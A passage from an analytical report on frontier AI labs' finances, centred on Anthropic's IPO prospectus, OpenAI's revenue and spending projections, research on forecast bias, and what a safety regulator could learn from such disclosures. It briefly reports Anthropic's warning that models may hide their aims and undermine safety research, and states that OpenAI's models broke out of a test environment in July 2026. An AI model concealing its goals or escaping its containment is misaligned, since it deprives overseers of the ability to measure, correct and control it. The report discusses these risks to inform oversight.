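| $895.4 billion | 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same, updated |

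Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion falls between the October and November totals. The November total is the best figure, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) also gives its timing. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. It expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

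Customers have promised to pay Anthropic far less than it has promised to pay others. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue. Its coverage (contracted revenue divided by fixed payments) was about 2.3% for the $475 billion of cloud computing payments alone, and 1.2% for the full $900.9 billion.

Coverage of 2.3% makes Anthropic look closer to ruin than it is. The ratio compares customer contracts that mostly last a few years with payment commitments that run for nearly two decades. It also leaves out most of the company's sales, because about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use and can stop with little or no notice. Those customers have been loyal so far. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Coverage also ignores cash in the bank. Comparing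 the next 12 months of payments with other sources of money gives a very different result.

| Set against the $70.7 billion due in 12 months | Amount | Share of the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue, if all of it fell in that year | $10.8 billion | 15% |
| A year of sales at the third-quarter rate | $67.8 billion | 96% |
| Liquidity at the end of September | $146.6 billion | 207% |

The payments in later years are harder to cover. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, as seems likely, about $381 billion falls between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. Sales would have to rise by 73% from the third-quarter rate to match that, before Anthropic paid any salaries. At the third quarter's rate of growth, this would take less than five months. If sales stopped growing, the gap would be about $49 billion a year. $264 billion would cover that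 for five years at most, and for less time in practice because Anthropic has many other costs.

Anthropic similarly told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. In the same document, it said it expected growth to slow. This is an unusually clear statement of commercial pressure, though the pressure applies much more to 2028 than to 2026.

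The bills are also somewhat more flexible than they look. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If a data centre opens a year late, the payments for it start a year late. The delay would still hurt Anthropic, which would have to rent more computers at short notice.

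Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab that orders too little computing loses customers to its competitors, while one that orders too much may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a pessimistic case for growth, near the 10th percentile, so that it could still meet its obligations. If its forecasts are sound, the company is accepting about a one-in-ten chance that growth will fall below its plan. The long contracts are thus partly a way to reduce competitive pressure now at the risk of financial strain later. A regulator who looked only at this year's accounts would miss that risk.

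### Funding tied to sales

The exhibits, which are contracts and other documents attached to a prospectus, contain a kind of funding condition that had been mostly a theoretical worry. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. Such a target doesn't mention safety or any particular model, but if Anthropic were slightly short of one near a deadline, it would have a strong reason to launch a new model early.

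With more than $200 billion available, Anthropic could afford to lose $30 billion. The clause would matter more if growth stalled, because then the company would be likely to miss its targets and need the money at the same time.

An arrangement involving the chip designer Broadcom uses notes worth up to $42 billion to pay the rent on Anthropic's chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If the full amount were outstanding from the start and none of it were repaid, the debt would grow to about $65 billion in five years. Deferring the payments preserves cash now, so it would make the company's runway look longer even as the debt grew. Outsiders would have had little chance of learning the interest rate without the exhibits.

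### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Most companies use this section to warn about competition and recessions. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own people share this concern.

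Anthropic's models write much of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. The company warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. The models have also become better at concealing their aims, so the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

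A regulator can learn something about safety pressure from these statements that the accounts do not show. When models do more of the safety research, a lab can cut the human hours it spends on safety and still report as much research as before. Determining whether that cut is a gain in efficiency or a loss of control requires the measurement that Anthropic expects to become harder.

The amendment of 2 November, filed a week after the prospectus, added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that brings extra safety requirements. The public, and any regulator who was reading, could therefore learn from a securities filing that a safety threshold was close. The warning probably fell within the disclosure rules because the extra requirements could slow the company down,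 which would matter to investors.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic was telling investors that its commercial survival depended on the kind of progress that its safety policy treats as dangerous. He also found that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier development on its own, which matches the position it took when it gave up its promise to pause.

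Anthropic also listed its caution as a business risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety. In February, for example, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic told investors that, however the case ended, the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. None of the six indicators would capture this kind of pressure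 from a government customer unless the customer was a large one.

### How frank were the warnings?

Readers disagreed about whether the risk disclosures were candid. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to list. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI, thought they played the danger down. He complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment as an ordinary engineering problem and made itself sound as much like a normal company as possible. The two were judging by different standards. A warning about human extinction is extraordinary in a prospectus, but saying that AI "could" be catastrophic is restrained compared with Amodei's public estimate that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

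Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing treats job losses, rogue agents and concentrated power only as things that might cost Anthropic money. He proposed a separate public statement of the risks to everyone else. He also noticed Anthropic's warning that its own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". That risk gives a listed lab a reason to choose its words more carefully than a private one would. But investors can also sue over a risk that the company knew about and left out, and the new sentence about the safety threshold suggests that this pressure to disclose is real.

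Anthropic can reply that it publishes more than investors require. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests with those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Its president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. Chakravorti answers that such disclosures from the company describe effort more than results. He is right that a regulator needs results, but they are hard to report for dangers that haven't happened yet.

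### Who can delay a release?

The prospectus settled most of the open questions about control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) divides power among five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the other directors |
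| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are well placed to defend a costly delay. But their power is to choose and remove directors, which is slow compared with a launch decision. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, and that it resembled a good governance body more than an AI safety body. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz ran in German days before the filing, had described a more powerful trust that could stop company decisions.

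Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the trust's terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that, under the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year before they can sue, and keep them throughout the case. The shares sold in the IPO alone were worth $93.5 billion, so a 10% holding would have cost more than $9 billion at the offer price. A pension fund that suspected Anthropic of ignoring the trust could ask questions or sell its shares, but it would struggle to sue. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

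Sharma also described how Anthropic decides whether to release a model. A team tests each model for abilities that could help hackers, and the company then decides case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold it. A board committee helps to oversee safety and security. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision, but if their case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models already posing similar risks, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

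That exception is aimed at competitive pressure. One would expect a lab afraid of falling behind to claim that rivals are doing the same thing, so it makes sense to require a second opinion from people who don't own shares. How well the exception works depends on who decides whether an argument relies "heavily" on rivals. If the chief executive decides, he can avoid the extra approval by putting more weight on another argument.

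*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the founders' votes could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but leave decisions about safety to a small group. The research on factories that barely met their profit forecasts supports the first half of that argument, because founders who can't be voted out have less to fear from a bad quarter. But they can't make staff or lenders ignore the share price, and employees who hold shares would notice at once if it fell by a fifth after a missed forecast.

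Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, but they can influence the company in other ways. Google supplies at least $121 billion of computing and may be able to withhold $30 billion of funding. A regulator who saw only the table of shareholders, and not the contracts, would have underestimated Google's power.

### The missing safety figures

Reporting on Anthropic's prospectus has not included three numbers that a safety regulator would want: how much the company spends on safety, how much a delayed release would cost, and how much executive pay depends on safety. One of them could still be in the 240,000-word document, but a company that wants credit for its caution would have had good reason to put a large safety budget where journalists would see it.

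Kahn and Nolan report research spending by type, such as computing, but give no figure for safety. Research computing cost Anthropic $9.7 billion in six months, but readers can't tell how much of that went toward making models safer.

Sharma suggested that before approving a launch, a company should work out how a 90-day delay would affect its cash, its customers and its executives' pay. Anthropic has not published such an analysis, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. If a 90-day delay kept sales flat for a quarter in which they would otherwise have grown by 47%, as they did in the third quarter, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion of revenue, equal to 3% of the $264 billion it had available after the IPO. This probably overstates the immediate loss, because much of the growth comes from existing models. But it leaves out customers who switch to a rival during the delay and never return,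 which is the loss that would most concern a worried executive.

Press reports on pay have covered salary, shares and share options. Amodei earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei pulled in $18 Million last Year* (2026) adds that his salary had recently doubled to $1.4 million. His existing shares are worth far more. Gerut's *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026) implies that each founder has a stake of about $29 billion. A 5% rise in the share price would be worth $1.4 billion to each of them, nearly 80 times Amodei's pay for 2025. Even if a tenth of that pay depended on safety, the $1.8 million at stake would be only about 0.1% of his gain from the rise.

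The founders' circumstances make this less damning. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a person with $29 billion may not care much about another billion. Because their stakes are equal, no founder gains much more than the others from a launch. An engineer with $5 million in shares and a mortgage probably has stronger incentives.

### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

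SpaceX's prospectus came out about five months before Anthropic's, and one of its most useful disclosures was about Anthropic. Augment noted in June that a rival's filing had revealed Anthropic's largest known contract, and SpaceX had just filed. Kahn lists SpaceX's AI arm among Anthropic's main cloud suppliers. If the minimum payments to Amazon and Microsoft were the same in October as in November, about $120 billion of the $389.9 billion total was for SpaceX. Anthropic therefore depends for much of its computing on the owner of a competing lab, which earns money when Anthropic grows but could also benefit as a competitor if Anthropic did badly.

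A SpaceX filing covers the whole group, which limits what regulators can learn from it about xAI, just as Alphabet's reports limit what they can learn about Google DeepMind. xAI can draw on money from rockets and satellite internet, so a runway calculated for SpaceX would not show whether the AI business could support itself. A broken safety commitment at xAI is also unlikely to be material to SpaceX as a whole.

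Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, before either American company. Their prospectuses showed far smaller companies under much greater financial strain. Zhipu had revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024 and spent 2.2 billion yuan on research, seven times as much. By comparison, Anthropic's spending on research computing was 60% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. MiniMax lost $512 million on revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, though much of that loss, like Anthropic's, came from revaluing investors' rights and used no cash.

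Zhipu raised about $560 million from its listing and MiniMax about $620 million. Anthropic would have spent either sum on research computing in less than two weeks.

A safety regulator would benefit from Hong Kong's rule that a company applying to list must state that it has enough working capital for at least 12 months from the date of its prospectus. American rules require companies to discuss their cash needs over the next year and beyond, but not to state that they have enough. A lab's directors could make the Hong Kong statement twice, once based on their normal plans and once assuming their next model comes out 90 days late.

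## How optimistic are private companies' projections?

A statement that a lab has enough money for the next 12 months is only as reliable as the projections behind it. A regulator could also use those projections to see how heavily the lab is counting on its next model. But private companies write projections largely for people they want money from, so the figures may be too optimistic to rely on.

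Forecast bias measures how far a company's projections tend to miss in one direction. For a single projection, the calculation is:

forecast bias = (forecast − actual) ÷ forecast

A company that forecasts $100 million of sales and makes $80 million has a bias of 20%. If it makes $130 million, the bias is −30%. For sales, a positive bias means the company was too optimistic. For spending, optimism produces a negative bias, because the company spends more than it forecast. Any one forecast can be wrong because of bad luck, so it takes many forecasts to establish a bias.

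### Why companies aim high

Suppose a start-up needs $100 million, and investors will value it at ten times the sales it projects for the year after next. If it projects $50 million, investors value it at $500 million and take a fifth of its shares. Projecting $80 million raises the valuation to $800 million and reduces the investors' share to an eighth. A higher projection therefore lets the founders keep more of the company, and nobody can check it against actual sales for two years.

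Investors often encourage optimistic projections. For *The sandwich game* (2021), Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues interviewed European entrepreneurs and venture capitalists, who fund young private companies in return for shares. One investor typically wanted to see growth of more than 50% a year. An entrepreneur said that founders were "almost forced to lie", and that investors would have refused to fund a plan that projected 2023 sales of 3 million instead of 8 million.

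Funded companies' projections would be somewhat too optimistic even if every founder were honest. If ten equally good companies make honest forecasts, a few will overestimate by chance. Investors are more likely to fund those companies, which will then tend to fall short of their forecasts.

Exaggeration can also hurt a company, because investors compare the forecasts with the results. Collewaert and colleagues studied 320 one-year revenue forecasts from 82 companies that a large European venture capital firm had already funded. The more inflated a company's forecasts were, the more likely the firm was to move it into a higher risk category. They found no evidence that inflated forecasts helped companies raise their next round.

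Companies run by their founders exaggerated less, and the same pattern appeared in 148 forecasts from 51 companies funded by a second venture capital firm. Founders expect to deal with the same investors for years, so they have more to lose from a reputation for overpromising. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a co-founder as chief executive, which is mildly reassuring. But the result applies to forecasts made to existing investors. Collewaert and colleagues suggest that founders may be more tempted than others to mislead when seeking their first funding.

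### Start-ups and the distant future

The size of a company's forecasting error depends on how far ahead it forecasts. *Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts* (Armstrong, Davila and colleagues, 2007) compared forecasts with results at private, venture-backed American companies. IESE Insight's summary of the study, *Profiting from prediction bias*, gives the size of the errors in profit forecasts.

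| Years ahead | Revenue forecast | Cost forecast | Overstatement of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Slightly too low | Too low | 35% |
| Three | Too high | Too high | 67% |
| Five | Far too high | Too high | 122% |

IESE Insight suggests that companies may do this deliberately. Low costs for next year make the company look careful with cash, modest sales show why it needs more money, and huge sales in year five give investors a reason to provide it. The later years also have a more innocent explanation. A company whose sales never take off doesn't hire the staff it planned to, so it will have overestimated its costs as well.

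Biotechnology companies, whose value lies mostly in patents and research, overstated revenue much more than retailers did. They overstated it by 49% one year ahead and 305% five years ahead, while retailers understated it by 41% at one year and overstated it by 3% at five. (A bias of 305% is impossible under the definition used here, since revenue can't fall below zero. If the study divided by actual revenue, its 305% corresponds to a bias of about 75% under the definition here.) An AI lab looks more like a biotechnology company than a retailer, because much of its value depends on models it hasn't built yet.

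Mokwa and Sievers (2012) found in *Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups* that German start-ups overestimated their revenue even one year ahead, and their costs at every horizon. Teams with previous management experience overestimated by more, so naivety is unlikely to explain the bias. The German and American studies have different results for next year's revenue, but in both, companies greatly overestimated revenue in later years.

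Both probably understate the problem, because a company that closes in its third year has no fifth-year results to compare with its forecast. Collewaert and colleagues similarly had to leave out 29 companies with only one year of data. The companies in these samples were also much smaller than a frontier lab. Those in the European sample had average assets of €4.9 million, roughly what OpenAI now takes in every hour.

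### Companies that listed through a shell

Larger companies have left a public record of their projections by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC). A SPAC is a listed shell that holds investors' cash while it looks for a private company to merge with. The merger makes that company public without an ordinary IPO. Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) examined two decades of these mergers in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*. Investors received at least one projection in 80% of the mergers, and the average projection reached almost four years ahead.

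The companies met only 35% of the revenue forecasts whose dates had passed. They projected average growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently gone through an ordinary IPO actually grew by 41%.

Compounding explains much of why forecast bias grows with the horizon. If a company projects growth of 116% a year and achieves 41%, its bias is 35% after one year, 72% after three and 88% after five, even though the error in its annual growth rate is the same every year.

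*Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and George, 2021) examined 142 mergers and found that the faster the growth a company projected, the more biased its projections were. A larger study, *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023), collected 480 mergers and had first-year results for 231 companies. The average miss was 119% of actual revenue, but the median was 5%, or about 4% by the definition used here.

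The average is so much higher because some companies sold almost nothing. A company that forecasts $10 million and sells $1 million has missed by 900% of its actual revenue. Most were much closer. A quarter of the companies beat their first-year forecast by at least 5% of actual revenue, and another quarter fell short by 35% or more. The typical forecast was fairly good for a single year, but a regulator who knew only the average would think these forecasts were worthless.

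The companies with the boldest growth forecasts missed by the most, but their past annual sales averaged only about $5 million, compared with $670 million for the most cautious. Once Dambra and colleagues controlled for past revenue, bold forecasts no longer predicted larger misses. A lack of sales history may therefore be a better warning sign than a bold forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic had very little sales history in 2022 but have plenty now.

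These results may not carry over fully to companies that choose an ordinary IPO, because some companies may have merged with a shell to advertise ambitious projections. The 2023 study also left out biotechnology companies, mergers without an investor presentation and shells that lost their listing before the merger. Still, optimism isn't limited to SPACs. Blankespoor and colleagues cite a review of 22 studies of IPO forecasts in 11 countries, and most of the studies found that companies were too optimistic.

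### What OpenAI and Anthropic projected

The labs' own record on revenue looks very different. Neither company has routinely published its projections, so the table uses those reported in the press.

| Lab and date of projection | Subject | Projected | Outcome | Forecast bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue in 2023 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −400% |
| OpenAI, December 2022 | Revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion | −270% |
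| OpenAI, September 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | $11.6 billion | $13.1 billion | −13% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2025 | Revenue in 2026 | About $30 billion | About $35 billion (estimate) | −17% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Annualized revenue in late 2026 | About $62 billion | $50 billion | 19% |
| Anthropic, December 2023 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2024 | $0.85 billion | About $1 billion | −18% |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Annualized revenue at the end of 2026 | $20–26 billion | $68 billion by the third quarter | −162% to −240% |
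| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Revenue, April to June 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | −6% |

Reuters reported OpenAI's 2022 projections about two weeks after ChatGPT launched, too early to know how popular it would become. Reuters also reported Anthropic's projections from 2023 and 2025, and the *New York Times* reported OpenAI's from 2024. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) gives the outcomes for 2023 and 2024. Longterm Wiki traces the $30 billion projection to a plan to grow revenue 2.3-fold in 2026.

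OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is an estimate because the year isn't over. The research firm Sacra's company profile, *OpenAI*, gives $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second. Revenue in the third was about $10 billion. If sales continue at an annual rate of $50 billion, the fourth quarter will add $12.5 billion, for a total of almost $35 billion.

Anthropic's most accurate projection, for quarterly sales, was also the easiest to make. Augment had described it by 4 June, so Anthropic probably already knew a good part of the quarter's sales when it gave investors the projection. Its profit projection was less accurate, as it expected an operating profit of $559 million and made about $1.0 billion.

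OpenAI's projections of its cash needs have been far too low. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* gives two versions of these projections, both from The Information. The final column adds up the yearly figures for the five years covered by the latest projection.

| Date of OpenAI's projection | Cash used in 2025 | Cash used in 2026 | Total for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
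| Early 2025 | $7 billion | $8 billion | $14 billion gained |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $9 billion | $17 billion | $69 billion used |
| February 2026 | | $25 billion | |
| Late 2026 | $8.5 billion (outcome) | $45 billion | $278 billion used |

Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, attributes the 2025 outcome and the $278 billion total to the *Financial Times*. In less than two years, OpenAI went from expecting to generate a little cash over the rest of the decade to expecting to use more than $250 billion. If it uses $45 billion this year, the bias in its projections for 2026 will be −463% for the projection from early 2025, −165% for the next and −80% for the one from February.

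OpenAI thus often beat its revenue projections but also spent more than it projected. In the third quarter of 2025, it expected 2026 revenue of about $30 billion and a cash outflow of $17 billion, which implies spending of roughly $47 billion. It now looks likely to have revenue of $35 billion and a cash outflow of $45 billion, which implies spending of about $80 billion. That would be about $5 billion more revenue and $33 billion more spending than it planned.

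Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern. It told investors in 2025 that it would use cash equal to roughly a third of its revenue in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). In the first half of 2026, it instead took in cash equal to 24% of revenue. It had also told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. Its spending has grown enormously, but until the summer its sales grew faster. The second half may look worse because its payments for computing are rising.

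The start-ups in the earlier studies overestimated both sales and costs, while OpenAI underestimated both. Higher sales could explain part of its extra spending, because more customers need more computers, but $5 billion in extra sales can't explain $33 billion in extra spending. OpenAI has kept deciding to build more, so a regulator can learn from the overrun about its ambitions and its fear of falling behind, as well as its skill at forecasting.

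The record covers the two most successful independent labs, so it is biased toward companies that did well. Projections from developers that struggled financially, such as Stability AI, would probably look more like those of ordinary start-ups. People also tend to leak projections when a lab is raising money, and they choose which ones to leak.

### OpenAI's missed target

OpenAI's run of beating its revenue projections seems to have ended this autumn. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. A source told the newspaper that this was nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, which implies that OpenAI expected about $62 billion. According to Landymore's summary of the report, insiders blamed customers for not increasing their spending, and the newest model,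 GPT-6.2, had a disappointing debut.

Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026) quotes *The Guardian*, which said the news had led investors to sell technology shares. All of this coverage appears to rest on one *Journal* report with unnamed sources. It is also unclear when OpenAI set the outlook, and whether it was a realistic forecast or a stretch target to motivate the sales staff.

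The outlook wasn't absurd given OpenAI's past growth. Epoch AI calculated in *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) that the company's annualized revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year and would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025, which is about what happened. Another year at that pace would have brought revenue to $64 billion. OpenAI may have expected its past growth to continue, a common mistake among managers of much smaller companies.

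Adjusting OpenAI's outlook for its record would have made a regulator's forecast even less accurate. The company had beaten its last two annual projections by about 15%, so the obvious correction would have raised the outlook from $62 billion to $71 billion. Past forecast errors are a poor guide when growth suddenly slows, which is when a regulator would most need a good forecast.

Experts can be wrong about how much growth is possible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* examined OpenAI's plan to reach $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion that quickly. This was a good reason to doubt the plan, but in 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $14 billion in February to $68 billion in the third quarter.

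Differences in how companies count revenue can also hide a missed projection. In September many outlets, including Axios, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the figure came from an attempt to calculate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can count the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense, while OpenAI may count only its own share. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. But if a regulator compared a $62 billion outlook under OpenAI's method with $70 billion under Anthropic's, OpenAI would appear to have beaten its target by 13%.

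The same problem affects spending projections. Fortune reported that OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion in 2025 and lose $9 billion. Its audited costs were $34 billion, but the projected loss was close to the $8.5 billion of cash it used, so the projection probably left out share-based pay and other non-cash costs. A regulator would therefore need a lab's definitions along with its projections.

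### Why a prospectus leaves projections out

Extending the rules for listed companies to private labs would not give regulators these figures, because those rules don't require American companies to publish forecasts of revenue, spending or cash. When Anthropic warned investors that its growth would slow, for example, the rules didn't require it to say by how much.

The law also discourages a company from volunteering a forecast when it first lists. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that makes it harder for investors to sue a listed company over a forecast that turns out wrong. The company must warn readers about the risks, and it loses the protection if it knew the forecast was false. Congress left IPOs out because it doubted the reliability of information from private firms, according to Dambra and colleagues. Most companies therefore avoid the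 legal risk by leaving projections out of their prospectuses.

Many companies that merged with a SPAC published projections because they assumed that the safe harbour covered them. The SEC increased their expected liability in January 2024, which narrowed the difference between a SPAC merger and an ordinary IPO, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026).

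The 2023 study supports Congress's concern about protecting investors. It found that small investors bought more shares in companies that projected faster growth, but found no consistent sign that institutions did. In the year after the merger, the companies with the boldest forecasts did 61 percentage points worse than similar listed companies, and those with the most cautious forecasts did 19 points worse. A safety regulator could read such projections without risking money, because it wouldn't be buying shares.

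Listing brings a company within the safe harbour for its later reports, so Anthropic can now publish forecasts at less risk. Those forecasts are unlikely to extend far ahead. Only 38% of the companies in the study by Blankespoor and colleagues gave any guidance in the year after their merger, and it covered about the next seven months on average. Guidance from companies fresh from an ordinary IPO extended about as far. A forecast of that length would cover the next model but not the large payments that both labs owe from 2028. A law meant to show regulators those years would have to specifically require the company's internal plan.

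### Reading the gap between plan and result

A regulator can learn from a projection even if it turns out to be wrong. A lab hires staff, orders computers and makes promises to investors based on its projections, so a large gap between projected and actual results creates pressure that the latest accounts may not yet show.

If OpenAI's 2027 revenue fell 20% short of the $105 billion it expects and spending stayed the same, its net cash outflow would rise from $40 billion to $61 billion. OpenAI could cancel some projects, but it has already signed contracts for much of the computing. Its executives would know about the shortfall months before the loss appeared in any annual report.

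Different gaps suggest different kinds of pressure.

| Result compared with the plan | What it suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue is lower and spending isn't | Financial strain is growing | OpenAI in late 2026 |
| Revenue is higher, but spending exceeds the plan by more | The lab is racing its rivals and may face strain later | OpenAI for most of 2026 |
| Revenue is higher and covers the extra spending | Little strain, though competitive pressure may be high | Anthropic in early 2026 |
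| Revenue only just meets the plan, quarter after quarter | Staff may be straining to reach the target | Firms that barely met analysts' forecasts |

The last row has the best evidence, because factories that narrowly met earnings forecasts had more injuries than others. Nobody has tested how the other three relate to safety at AI labs, and each has innocent explanations. A lab may overspend because chips became more expensive, or miss its revenue target because a customer delayed a contract until January.

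A company can even miss a projection because it kept a safety commitment. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra just before its planned launch in October, and the internal outlook may have included sales from it. If so, that decision caused part of the 20% shortfall. Regulators could then learn little from the missed target about how OpenAI treated that model, but the miss would increase the pressure on its decision about the next one.

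### What labs would do if regulators read their forecasts

Labs would probably change their projections once a regulator began to read them. If a large shortfall led to an inspection, the easiest way for a lab to avoid one would be to forecast lower sales and higher costs. It could do this without lying, because a fast-growing lab can justify a wide range of forecasts. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its computing around a pessimistic case, and a company could submit that kind of case as its forecast.

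A lab would find it harder to give regulators low projections if they asked for the plan that its board had approved and its investors had seen. A lab raising money wants to show investors high projected sales, and it can't show regulators lower ones in the same document. This approach works best for OpenAI, which is still looking for investors. Anthropic has less need to impress investors with a private plan now that it has listed, and it has good reason to set targets that it can beat.

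A more serious risk is that executives would give the board a cautious written plan but discuss their actual targets in meetings. A regulator could check for this by comparing the plan with spending decisions, such as computing orders and sales bonuses. A lab that forecasts $60 billion of revenue but orders enough computers to serve $100 billion probably has a higher target than the one it gave its regulator.

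The European evidence gives some reason to think repeated checks help. Founders who expected to face the same investors again exaggerated less, and the venture capital firm noticed when companies kept missing their forecasts. A regulator could do the same by keeping every version of a plan and asking the lab to explain each large change. Any one of OpenAI's projections for 2026 would have looked like an ordinary business plan on its own, but comparing several revealed much more.

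Regulators would also need to avoid penalising a lab just for missing its plan. If OpenAI had expected a fine for falling short of its autumn outlook, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra would have cost it even more.

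## What does reporting to investors leave out?

A lab could give regulators full accounts and an honest forecast and still leave out most of what they need to know about danger. The materiality test serves investors, who mostly care about what could cost them money, while a safety regulator has to care about harm to anyone. These concerns overlap when a company would have to pay for the damage it caused, but in the worst AI accidents strangers would bear most of the damage.

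### A catastrophe that investors can ignore

Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and its newest model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the expected harm would be $1.3 billion a year. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Even if the epidemic destroyed the company, their expected loss would be $100 million a year, or 0.01% of the lab's value, while share prices often move by 1% in a day.

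Investors' actual loss would probably be even smaller, since victims might never trace the virus to a model, and a court might blame only the person who released it. Under *Basic v. Levinson*, the lab's lawyers would consider both the probability of such an event, which is tiny, and the size of the loss, which limited liability caps. They could reasonably conclude that the lab didn't have to disclose the risk.

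Companies can disclose more than they must, and Anthropic's prospectus warned of catastrophe. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that models could develop faster than safeguards, which "could adversely affect our business". But a company can give such a warning without estimating how likely an accident is or how many people it could hurt.

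Even if competition caused all of AI's dangers, a materiality test could miss those that don't reduce investors' returns. A factory that pollutes a river to save money is an ordinary commercial risk, but most of the harm falls on people downstream. Some advocates of disclosure still think materiality is the right test. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, argue that courts and boards already understand materiality, and that AI's risks come from companies chasing profit and market share, not from rogue models. Their dismissal of rogue models looks weaker since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

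### Boeing before the crashes

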